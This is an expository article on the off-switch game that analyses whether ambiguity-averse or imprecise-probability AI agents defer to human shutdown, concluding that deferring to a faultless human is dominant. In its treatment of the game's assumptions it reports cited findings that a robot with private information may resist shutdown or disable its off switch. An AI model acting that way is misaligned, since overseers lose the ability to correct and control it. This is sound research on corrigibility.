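# Ambiguity-averse and imprecise-probability AI agents in off-switch games

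## The off-switch game and why an expected-utility robot defers

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of an AI system and a person who may want to turn it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built it in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when a machine that works on someone's behalf has a reason to keep its off switch working. They proved that it has such a reason if it is unsure what the person wants and the person judges well, because it then expects letting her decide to be at least as good as any other option. The machine in their proof assigns a single probability to each thing it is unsure about and chooses the option with the highest average payoff. A different machine might keep a range of probabilities where it has little evidence, and judge each option by its worst average payoff in that range. Whether that machine would still let a person switch it off depends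 on details that the original proof leaves out.

The worry behind the off-switch game is old. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable machine would tend to protect itself even if nobody had designed it to, because it is unlikely to reach its goal once it is off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they got a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. With the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to find a positive reason for a machine to leave its switch alone.

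### The moves and the payoffs

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering a plan worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ is positive if the plan would benefit her and negative if it would harm her. If the robot is off, the payoff is 0 by convention. The robot aims to maximize the human's payoff, so the two players want the same thing, but only the human knows $U$. The robot has only a belief about it, perhaps because she cannot write her preferences down in full or because she knows some fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

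The robot moves first and has three options. It can *act*, which means carrying out the plan without giving the human a say, for example by disabling the off switch. It can *switch itself off*. Or it can *defer*, which means proposing the plan and carrying out the human's decision. The human's choice affects the payoff only if the robot defers.

| Robot's move | Human approves | Human switches the robot off |
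|---|---|---|
| Act | $U$ | $U$ |
| Defer | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the basic version, the human makes no mistakes, so she approves the plan exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Deferring therefore produces $U$ when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, that is, $\max(U, 0)$.

The result depends entirely on this link between her decision and the worth of the plan. Suppose instead that the switch went off at random, and the plan went through with a fixed chance $q$ regardless of its worth. Deferring would then be worth $q$ times the expected value of $U$. That number lies between 0 and the value of acting, so it can never exceed the larger of the two, and the robot has no reason to welcome interruptions that are unrelated to the plan's worth.

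### The theorem and its proof

Let the robot have a probability distribution over $U$, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the expectation under that distribution. Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

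Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human approves exactly when $U \geq 0$, then $\Delta \geq 0$, so deferring is never worse than the other two moves. If the robot also assigns positive probability both to $U > 0$ and to $U < 0$, then $\Delta > 0$, and deferring is the only best move.

For any value of $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. Averaging preserves inequalities that hold in every case, so $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0, which proves the first part. For the second part, $\max(U,0)$ is strictly greater than $U$ whenever the plan is bad, so deferring strictly beats acting if a bad plan has positive probability. Similarly, $\max(U,0)$ is strictly greater than 0 whenever the plan is good, so deferring strictly beats switching off if a good plan has positive probability.

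A little algebra puts the incentive in a form that is easier to read:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\,\}.$$

The left-hand term is what the robot gains by deferring instead of switching off, which is the benefit of the good plans. The right-hand term is what it gains by deferring instead of acting, which is the harm avoided when the human stops the bad plans. The incentive to defer is the smaller of the two gains, because the robot always compares deferring with the better alternative.

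The argument holds for any distribution, so even a robot that is almost sure its plan is good does best to defer. Its confidence affects only the size of the incentive to defer. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this incentive grows with the spread of the curve and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. The incentive falls to zero as the spread does, and a robot that is certain of $U$ does equally well whether or not it defers to a faultless human.

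Uncertainty about the goal usually matters less. In the standard model of sequential choice (the Markov decision process), a machine that is unsure of its reward can replace the possible rewards with their average without changing its behavior, because nothing it does will teach it more about the reward. That assumption fails in the off-switch game because the human's decision is evidence about $U$, and a robot that used only the average would ignore it.

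### Two worked examples

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's four inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice accepts, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she declines and the payoff is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the incentive to defer is 18 − 10 = 8. The second formula gives the same result, since there is a 40% chance that Alice would regret the booking, by 20 on average, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

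Neth then makes Rob more confident by moving the range to −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. Rob should still defer, as the theorem requires, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so, and even a small chance that Alice answers wrongly could erase that gain.

A simpler case makes it easier to compare the robot's decision rules. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 with probability $1-p$. Acting is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth $10p$, because she allows the plan only when it is good. The incentive to defer is the smaller of $10p$ and $10(1-p)$.

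| $p$ | Act | Defer | Switch off | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −3 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The standard case is $p = 0.65$. The robot believes the plan is probably good, and with no human to ask, it would go ahead with an expected payoff of 3. Deferring raises the expected payoff to 6.5, so the incentive to defer is 3.5. This gain comes entirely from the 35% chance that the plan is bad, in which case the human would stop it and prevent a payoff of −10.

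The 3.5 comes from the robot's uncertainty about the plan and the human's ability to judge it. If the plan were certain to be worth 3, acting would have the same expected value, but the incentive to defer would be zero because the human would have no bad plan to stop. If the human tossed a coin instead of judging the plan, deferring would be worth half of 3, or 1.5, and the robot would do better to act.

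Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a variant of the game where the robot gets only a noisy reading of a customer's preference. The average payoff was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, not as unsure as possible, as the table might suggest. More uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more plans to choose from. So $p$ is supposed to summarize the evidence accurately, which is a simple requirement when the evidence settles on a number.

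### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a well-known theorem about the value of information, meaning how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: why should anyone prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence? Good answered that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in the 1920s without publishing it, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

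Suppose an agent must choose one act $a$ from a fixed list, and can first make an observation that will give exactly one of several answers $e$. If it chooses now, it has to pick a single act for all the answers it might have received, so it can expect

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\, \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e].$$

If it looks first, it can pick a different act for each answer, and it can expect

$$\sum_e P(e)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e].$$

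The two expressions differ only in the order of summing and maximising, and a sum of maxima is never less than the maximum of the sums. Looking is strictly better unless the same act is best after every answer that has positive probability.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare choosing after looking with setting taxes state by state. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or it can give each state the regime that yields the highest income there. The second scheme yields at least as much income in every state, so it yields at least as much in total. The states stand for the possible answers, and the single national regime stands for a choice made without looking.

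In the example with $p = 0.65$, the possible answers are the human's approval and her refusal, and the available acts are to carry out the plan or to switch off. Choosing now is worth 3. If the robot learns her answer first, then after an approval, which has probability 0.65, it knows that the plan is good and carries it out for 10; after a refusal it switches off for 0. Learning her answer first is therefore worth 6.5, and the value of information is 3.5, which equals the incentive to defer. The two are equal because a robot that heard a faultless human's verdict and then chose for itself would always do what she had decided. Once she can be wrong, listening to her and deferring to her are no longer equivalent.

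### What the guarantee takes for granted

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the main assumptions behind Good's proof. Looking must not disturb the thing in question or spoil the available acts. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when asked whether he is sure it is dry, says he lit it earlier to check. In the hotel case, Rob's proposal would violate this assumption if it changed what Alice wants. The observation must also be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that it uses up no time, opportunities or money.

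A further assumption is that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization, replacing its old probabilities with its probabilities given what it has learned, and will then choose the best act by the new ones. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a captor to implant a worm that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. This prisoner has good reason not to look. Neth raises a more realistic version of the problem for AI. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated machine would have grounds to doubt that it will always update this way.

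The answers must also divide up the possibilities without overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock face whose single hand can point in 60 directions, and an observer who can tell the direction only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those three are even, so the observer will think "even" more likely when the truth is odd and, by the same reasoning, "odd" more likely when the truth is even. Someone who knows this and is about to bet on odd or even can do better by not looking. Observations need not make anything certain, though, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents whose observations only shift their probabilities.

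The basic off-switch game meets most of these conditions by construction. Asking does not lower the payoff, proposing the action does not change $U$, and the human's yes or no is unambiguous. The direct proof of the theorem does not involve updating, because a robot that defers carries out the human's decision and has no further choice to make.

The robot's deference also depends on conditions in the game itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates three of them: the robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the human must be rational enough for her decisions to indicate what she wants, and the robot must have no other source of the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted the last condition, because a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*,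 Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their result as showing that even a robot with the right goals can resist shutdown when it has private information.

The theorem also assumes that the robot has a single probability distribution over $U$ and maximises expected utility under it. By 1974 Good had recognised that his proof does not cover agents with imprecise probabilities, which fall outside standard expected utility theory, and he credited Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld with raising the problem. Neth applies the point to the off-switch game. Designers may well want machines that do not invent a precise probability where the evidence supports none, but the theorem does not guarantee that learning is worthwhile for such machines. In the running example, the values 3, 6.5 and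 3.5 all depend on $p$ being 0.65. If the evidence does not fix $p$, acting has no single expected value, and the robot needs some other rule for comparing it with deferring.

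## Describing the robot's uncertainty and choosing its decision rule

To predict what such a robot will do, an analyst needs to know which probabilities it considers plausible and how it chooses when those probabilities favor different options. Robots with the same evidence can differ on either point, and some will switch themselves off where others go ahead with the plan.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known example of evidence that does not determine a probability comes from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player names a color, draws a ball and wins $100 if the color matches. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when the choice is between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow", most people prefer "black or yellow".

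No single probability distribution justifies both preferences. The first makes sense only if red is more probable than black. Yellow wins either way in the second choice, so that preference makes sense only if black is more probable than red. In both choices, the player prefers the bet with known odds, 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second. This is a preference about *ambiguity*, uncertainty for which the evidence does not fix a single probability. Economists usually reserve the word *risk* for uncertainty with known odds.

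A simpler version uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes this version from a 1985 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. Within either urn, most people don't care which color they bet on, so their best estimate for red seems to be one half in both. Many still prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture. Einhorn and Hogarth attribute this to people's low confidence in their estimate for the other urn.

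### Replacing one probability with a set

An agent can represent ambiguity by keeping every probability distribution compatible with the evidence. This set is the agent's *credal set*. An ordinary expected-utility agent is the special case in which the set contains one distribution.

In the running example, the plan is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot has so far assigned probability $p = 0.65$ to its being good. Suppose instead that the robot has two pieces of evidence. Alice's past bookings suggest a probability of 0.9 that she would welcome the plan, a survey of similar travelers suggests 0.4, and the robot has no good reason to trust one over the other. It could average them and get 0.65 again, or it could keep every value of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.9 as a credal set. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) lists this kind of disagreement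 as one source of credal sets in medical decisions, along with rival models of the same process, quantities known only to within an interval, and unmeasured dependence between variables.

With a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions, an option $a$ with payoff $u(a)$ has a range of expected utilities. The *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* are the ends of that range:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}[u(a)] = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)], \qquad \overline{\mathbb{E}}[u(a)] = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)].$$

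Acting is worth $20p - 10$, so its lower expectation is −2 (at $p = 0.4$) and its upper expectation is 8 (at $p = 0.9$). Switching off is assumed to be worth exactly 0 for every $p$. This assumption matters because it makes acting the only ambiguous option, which gives any ambiguity-averse robot a reason to favor switching off.

The width of the interval matters as much as whether the robot uses one. Data alone seldom rule out much, so a robot that keeps every probability its records do not strictly exclude may keep almost all of them. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that the set of probabilities should represent what the agent believes, including hunches and vague common sense, and that beliefs are almost always more specific than the data alone imply. If background knowledge narrowed the robot's interval to between 0.55 and 0.75, the lower expectation of acting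 would rise from −2 to 1.

### Adding the human's mistakes

If the human can err, the robot needs probabilities for her mistakes as well as an interval for $p$, so it needs a set of *joint distributions*. Each distribution assigns probabilities to the four combinations of a good or bad plan with a right or wrong verdict. The simplest way to build the set is to take one interval for $p$ and another for her error rate, and assume that the two are independent. That assumption can mean two different things, which affect the set in opposite ways.

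An error rate for the human may mean that she is equally likely to err on a good plan as on a bad one. This shrinks the set because it fixes how her mistakes divide between the two. Suppose the plan is good with probability $p = 0.65$ and her overall error rate is 0.1. If a good plan is worth +10 and a bad one −10, deferring is worth 5.5 however her mistakes divide, because rejecting a good plan and approving a bad one each lose 10. If a bad plan is instead worth −30, deferring is worth 5.5 when all her mistakes are rejections of good plans and 3.5 when they are all approvals of bad ones. Assuming equal error rates gives 4.8, but an agent that does not know how her mistakes divide has to keep the whole range from 3.5 to 5.5.

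Independence may also mean that any value of $p$ can occur with any error rate, which enlarges the set. Suppose $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and the error rate between 0 and 0.2. If every pairing is possible, the worst one for deferring is $p = 0.4$ with an error rate of 0.2, and the lower expectation of deferring is 2. But the evidence might consist of two reports, one with $p = 0.4$ and no errors, where deferring is worth 4, and the other with $p = 0.9$ and an error rate of 0.2, where deferring is worth 7. Neither report contains the pairing that produced the value of 2.

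Many results about credal sets assume that the set is *convex*, which means that it contains every average of its members. But averaging can destroy independence. In each of the two reports, the human errs equally often on good and bad plans, but in their 50:50 average, 90% of her mistakes fall on good plans, which make up only 65% of all plans. So a designer cannot in general have both a convex set and an error rate that is unrelated to the quality of the plan. Adding the averages to the set doesn't change lower expectations, because an average of distributions never gives an option a lower value than the worst distribution in the mix, but it can change the answers that other decision rules give.

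### Five rules for choosing

The difference between the rules is easier to see without the human, when the robot can only act or switch itself off. Its interval for $p$ is still 0.4 to 0.9, which includes values above 0.5, where acting is better, and values below 0.5, where switching off is better.

*Maxmin expected utility*, which statisticians call Gamma-maximin, is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. A maxmin robot compares −2 with 0 and switches itself off. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes it as a more tractable and arguably more intuitive successor to a model that Schmeidler also published in 1989.

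Isaac Levi's *E-admissibility* rule permits exactly those options that maximise expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Here it permits both options, since $p = 0.9$ favors acting and $p = 0.4$ favors switching off. Levi added further tests for choosing among the permitted options, one of which is based on how secure each option is. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that two options permitted by Levi's theory may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. One test for this is to raise the payoff of acting by 0.1, which would break a tie but leaves both of the robot's options permitted.

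*Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley appears to favor, permits an option unless another single option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. It also permits both options here. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. The off-switch game has three, so they can disagree.

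*Alpha-maxmin* mixes pessimism with optimism. The agent gives weight $\alpha$ to the worst case and the rest to the best case, and chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\alpha\, \underline{\mathbb{E}}[u(a)] + (1-\alpha)\, \overline{\mathbb{E}}[u(a)].$$

*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) uses this rule to move from full ambiguity aversion (maxmin) at $\alpha = 1$ to full optimism at $\alpha = 0$. In the example, acting is worth $8 - 10\alpha$, so the robot acts if $\alpha$ is below 0.8 and switches off if $\alpha$ is above 0.8.

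*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available under the same distribution. The agent finds the largest shortfall that an option could have,

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big( \max_b \mathbb{E}_P[u(b)] - \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)] \Big),$$

and chooses the option for which this number is smallest. If the robot acts and $p$ is 0.4, it falls 2 short of what it could have had. If it switches off and $p$ is 0.9, it falls 8 short. So it acts. Minimax regret and maxmin are both cautious rules, and on identical evidence they give opposite answers.

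None of the five rules will select an option if another has a higher expected utility under every distribution in a closed set (one that includes its end points). An analyst of the off-switch game can therefore begin by checking whether deferring is better than the alternatives throughout the set. If it is, the robot will defer under all five rules.

### A choice that no single probability supports

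With three options, a maxmin agent can choose one that an expected-utility agent would never choose, whatever its beliefs. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example. Option A pays 1 if an event E occurs and 0 otherwise, B pays 1 if E does not occur and 0 otherwise, and C pays 0.4 for sure. The maxmin agent's probabilities for E range from 0.25 to 0.75.

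A and B each have a lower expectation of 0.25, so a maxmin agent picks C. But under any single probability, either E or not-E has a probability of at least 0.5, so A or B is worth at least 0.5 and beats C. The maxmin agent picks C because it judges A and B by different distributions, each the worst for that option, even though E cannot have a probability of both 0.25 and 0.75. The agent picks C only if its set includes probabilities for E both below 0.4 and above 0.6.

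Now let plan A book Alice a trip to the sea, let plan B book her a trip to the mountains, and let C be the off state. Alice would enjoy only one of these trips, and the robot does not know which. Subtracting 0.4 from every payoff and multiplying the result by 10 changes none of the comparisons and gives the off state its usual value of 0, with the right booking worth 6 and the wrong one −4. The table gives the verdicts for this case and the earlier one.

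| Rule | One plan or off ($p$ from 0.4 to 0.9) | Plan A, plan B or off (E from 0.25 to 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Off | Off |
| E-admissibility | Either | A or B |
| Maximality | Either | Any of the three |
| Alpha-maxmin | Act if $\alpha$ < 0.8 | A or B if $\alpha$ < 0.7 |
| Minimax regret | Act | Off |

The maxmin robot shuts itself down even though, under every probability it takes seriously, one of the two plans is better than shutting down. An E-admissible robot will not shut itself down, but its probabilities alone don't determine which trip it books. Neither robot is deferring to a human. The maxmin robot switches off without proposing a plan for anyone to judge, so its shutdown doesn't show that it accepts human control, though an observer might think so. It switches off because being off is the only option whose value it knows. If it were also unsure how bad being off would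 be, say because Alice might be stranded without a room, the same rule could lead it to book a trip.

Whether the robot shuts down also depends on whether random choices count as options. If it can toss a fair coin between the sea and the mountains, its expected payoff is 1 whatever Alice prefers, so tossing the coin beats being off under every distribution in the set. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that if the set is closed and an option is not best under any distribution in it, some random mixture of the options that are best under at least one of those distributions beats that option under all of them. Nehring thinks that randomising is nearly always feasible, since an agent can do it in its head. Iskandar admits random mixtures only if the analyst lists them as explicit strategies, because a health system often cannot toss a coin between treatments. Even with a coin, the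 robot has to stick to the result, because if it reconsiders after the toss, it faces the original three options and switches off.

The example also shows why it matters whether the credal set is convex. If C's payoff is 0.6 instead of 0.4, C is the best option whenever the probability of E is between 0.4 and 0.6. E-admissibility therefore permits C if the credal set is the whole interval from 0.25 to 0.75. If the robot keeps only the two end points, because it has two reports and no reason to believe anything in between, E-admissibility rules C out. A maxmin robot chooses C in both cases.

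### The case for ambiguity-averse machines

The simplest argument is that a precise probability is sometimes made up. In the running example, a robot that settles on $p = 0.45$ switches off and one that settles on 0.55 acts, but evidence that only narrows $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.9 does not favour either number. Troffaes makes the same point with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Of six bets on the outcome, three are each best for some probabilities in that range. An agent that picks a probability arbitrarily and then maximises expected utility will look decisive, but its decision comes from that arbitrary pick.

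Maxmin is cautious, but it guarantees that the agent's expected payoff will be at least the lower expectation of the option it chose, whichever distribution in the set is correct. Iskandar recommends the rule for people who want protection against unsupported optimism, such as a regulator who needs a conclusion to hold under every assumption the evidence leaves open. An AI system that can do serious damage is arguably in a similar position, at least if switching off is safe.

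Another argument concerns the people the machine serves. If Alice avoids bets with unknown odds, an assistant that takes such bets for her is not acting as she would. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) refers to a large body of evidence that people depart systematically from ordinary probabilistic models when they face ambiguity.

How far this argument goes depends on whom the robot works for. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms behind expected utility in an experiment where subjects knew that one of three states had probability 1/3 but not how the remaining 2/3 was divided between the other two. Subjects' choices were as consistent with expected utility as when they knew all the odds. Other theories had more scope to explain choices under ambiguity, but how well each theory fitted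 varied considerably from person to person. A robot would therefore have to find out whether its user is ambiguity-averse rather than assume it.

### The case against them

An obvious objection to maxmin is that it makes the robot too cautious. A maxmin agent judges each option only by the worst distribution in its set, so one far-fetched distribution can determine its choice. A robot whose values of $p$ run from 0.55 to 0.9 will act, but it will switch off if someone persuades it that 0.45 is also conceivable, however much evidence there is for the higher values. Troffaes notes that if the robot rules out no distribution, the rule reduces to ranking options by their worst possible payoff. The robot then prefers being off to any plan that could conceivably do harm, which includes most useful plans.

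There are milder versions, such as alpha-maxmin. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* also covers models in which the agent keeps the extreme distributions but penalizes those it is reluctant to consider, and models in which it averages over the distributions but is averse to the spread between them. These versions reduce the effect of a single bad distribution, but they give the designer another number to choose, which the evidence may not determine either.

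Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised a deeper objection in 2009, doubting that the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn are rational at all. In their view, economists had misread an experimental anomaly as a sign that people are unsure which probability is right. Their main argument was that an ambiguity-averse agent making a series of choices may refuse free information or abandon an earlier plan.

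Nehring, replying in the same issue of the journal, agrees that the literature had failed to show why a rational agent should be averse to ambiguity. He is less convinced by the argument about sequences, because one can also reason in the other direction. If ambiguity aversion is rational, then the difficulties are real and agents will have to accept them. He also thinks Al-Najjar and Weinstein were wrong to doubt ambiguity itself. An agent can have good reason to suspend judgment between several probabilities, and in his view the rational response is to look for a *robust* choice, one that has the most even support from all of them.

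Nehring illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. If a god exists, someone who follows the right one gets 9, someone who follows the wrong one gets −11, and a nonbeliever gets −10. If no god exists, a believer gets −1 and a nonbeliever gets 0. The evidence for every faith is the same, so picking one is no better than picking at random, though each may look attractive on its own. With more than 20 faiths, a random pick does worse on average than unbelief whether or not a god exists. Nehring concludes that unbelief is the robust choice.

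The same reasoning applies to the robot and its bookings, where whether it should switch off depends on the number of rival plans. With two plans, a coin toss between them is worth 1 on average, so switching off is hard to defend. If there is a third destination and only one of the three is right, a random pick is worth about −0.67 on average, whichever one Alice prefers. Switching off is then sensible, and it is the best option even for an ordinary expected-utility robot that considers the three destinations equally likely. An analyst therefore needs to count the rival plans before calling a robot too cautious for shutting itself down.

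Under robust choice, the right option can depend on which other options are available, even ones the robot would never choose. Nehring openly accepts this awkward consequence, although it breaks a standard condition of consistent choice. He also proposed a specific rule, which he considers probably too simple. For each extreme distribution in the set, the agent rescales the options' expected utilities so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then chooses the option whose lowest score across these distributions is highest. When the agent has only two options and they are incomparable, it tosses a fair coin. A robot with one plan and no human would therefore toss a coin between acting and switching off. This may be even-handed, but few designers would want it in a machine whose behavior they need to predict.

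Nehring raises another problem for anyone trying to infer a robot's decision rule from its behavior. A maxmin agent's set of distributions need not represent its beliefs. He cites a result by Marciano Siniscalchi that in many cases a maxmin agent with one set behaves exactly like an alpha-maxmin agent with a larger set. For example, consider a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs. A robot with $\alpha = 0.75$ and probabilities for the event from 0.25 to 0.75 gives the bet a value of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. A maxmin robot with probabilities from 0.375 to 0.625 gives it the same value, and the two agree on every other bet on that event. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the first robot's greater doubt from the second's greater pessimism by watching these choices.

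### Do existing AI systems choose this way?

Some research agents are built to follow maxmin. In *infra-Bayesian* reinforcement learning, a framework for agents whose models of the world may all be incomplete, an agent can keep several models without assigning probabilities to them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that does this and chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If the agent has only one model, it evaluates policies in the ordinary way.

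Language models are harder to classify because they have no explicit credal set to inspect, so researchers have to infer their attitudes from their answers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B a question from Ellsberg's paper 100 times each. All four gave the typical human, ambiguity-averse answer every time, although they often differed on other questions about preferences. But Ellsberg's question is one of the most widely discussed in economics, so the models could be repeating the usual answer. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may partly explain why larger models' preferences look more human.

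Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a sharper contrast in how the same kind of model treats known and unknown odds. Models that were allowed to reason before answering came close to maximising expected value in gambles with known odds. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they studied in detail, switched from the sure payment to the gamble almost exactly where the expected values crossed. But given a choice between a 50:50 bet and an otherwise identical bet with unknown odds, it strongly preferred the known odds. Tak and colleagues describe reasoning models' ambiguity aversion as near-complete.

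These results are weaker evidence for maxmin than they appear to be, because an expected-utility agent that considers both colors equally likely is indifferent between the two urns and loses nothing by always choosing the known one. A better test would measure the strength of the preference by keeping the known urn's prize at $100 and gradually raising the unknown urn's prize. An expected-utility agent should switch as soon as the unknown urn's prize exceeds $100, while a maxmin agent with probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 should switch only above $200. A model that switched at about $133 would fit either of the two robots whose choices are indistinguishable.

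Helzner used insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns to measure how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility as he varied the randomness of their output. His statistical model treats the system as trying to maximise expected utility and sometimes failing. A departure from expected utility could therefore come from ambiguity aversion, distorted beliefs or noise, and he does not present the results as a test of ambiguity aversion.

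The newest models have been tested more with known odds than with unknown ones. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, along with many variations. Frontier models from 2026 mostly maximised expected value, and did so more consistently than older ones. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. All these gambles had even, stated odds, so the results don't show how the same models choose when the odds are unknown. Qwen3-4B also came close to maximising expected value when the odds were known, but it stopped doing so when they were unknown.

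## Checking the simplest case, a human who never errs

Agents that dislike ambiguity sometimes turn down free information, and Neth sees this as a reason to doubt that they would defer. Good's theorem doesn't cover an ambiguity-averse robot, so the robot might see no benefit in learning about Alice's preferences and so have no reason to defer to her.

Neth notes that some researchers already recommend imprecise probabilities for AI, and that one proposal would allow ambiguity aversion in autonomous security systems. A referee suggested not building such machines, but Neth thinks this would be a significant loss for people who want a machine to share their attitude to ambiguity.

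The link between ambiguity aversion and avoiding information comes from Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The ambiguity aversion literature*. A 2008 draft of that paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, gives an example with an urn like Ellsberg's. The agent prefers to bet on "red or yellow", but would switch its bet to black if it learned that the ball wasn't yellow. To stop itself from switching, it chooses not to find out whether the ball is yellow. Learning that the ball isn't yellow would still leave the agent unsure whether it was red or black. A human who never errs would tell the robot for certain whether its plan is good, so the example doesn't show that an ambiguity-averse robot would avoid asking her.

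### Deferring is never worse, whatever the probabilities

In the running example, the payoffs in the original game are as follows.

| Robot's move | Plan is good | Plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 |

Deferring ties with acting for the highest payoff in one column and with switching off in the other. The proof of the original theorem showed that the same is true for any plan. One option *statewise dominates* another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world. This comparison doesn't use probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the robot has one probability distribution or many. If the robot's decision rule never ranks a dominating option below the option it dominates, deferring comes first or joint first.

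The five rules from the previous section all meet this condition. Raising an option's payoff in some state can't lower its expected utility under any distribution, so it can't lower the worst or best expectation, and maxmin and alpha-maxmin depend only on those two values. Because no other option does better than deferring under any distribution, deferring has a largest shortfall of 0 under minimax regret, and E-admissibility and maximality both permit it. Even Nehring's rule gives deferring the top score under every extreme distribution.

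Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume dominance in their critique, and say that every axiomatic model of ambiguity aversion they know of does too. So the agents they say avoid information would still rank deferring to a human who never errs at least as high as any other option.

Neth's second example is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes even when it knows the odds. Neth explains that such agents avoid information because they pay special attention to the risk that it will mislead them. A human who never errs won't mislead them, and Buchak's theory respects dominance, so robots that follow it have no reason to avoid information from that human either.

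The original game's result follows directly from the payoffs, so it doesn't require Good's theorem. Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't give a robot a reason to resist a human who never errs, as long as asking her doesn't itself lower the payoff or change what she wants.

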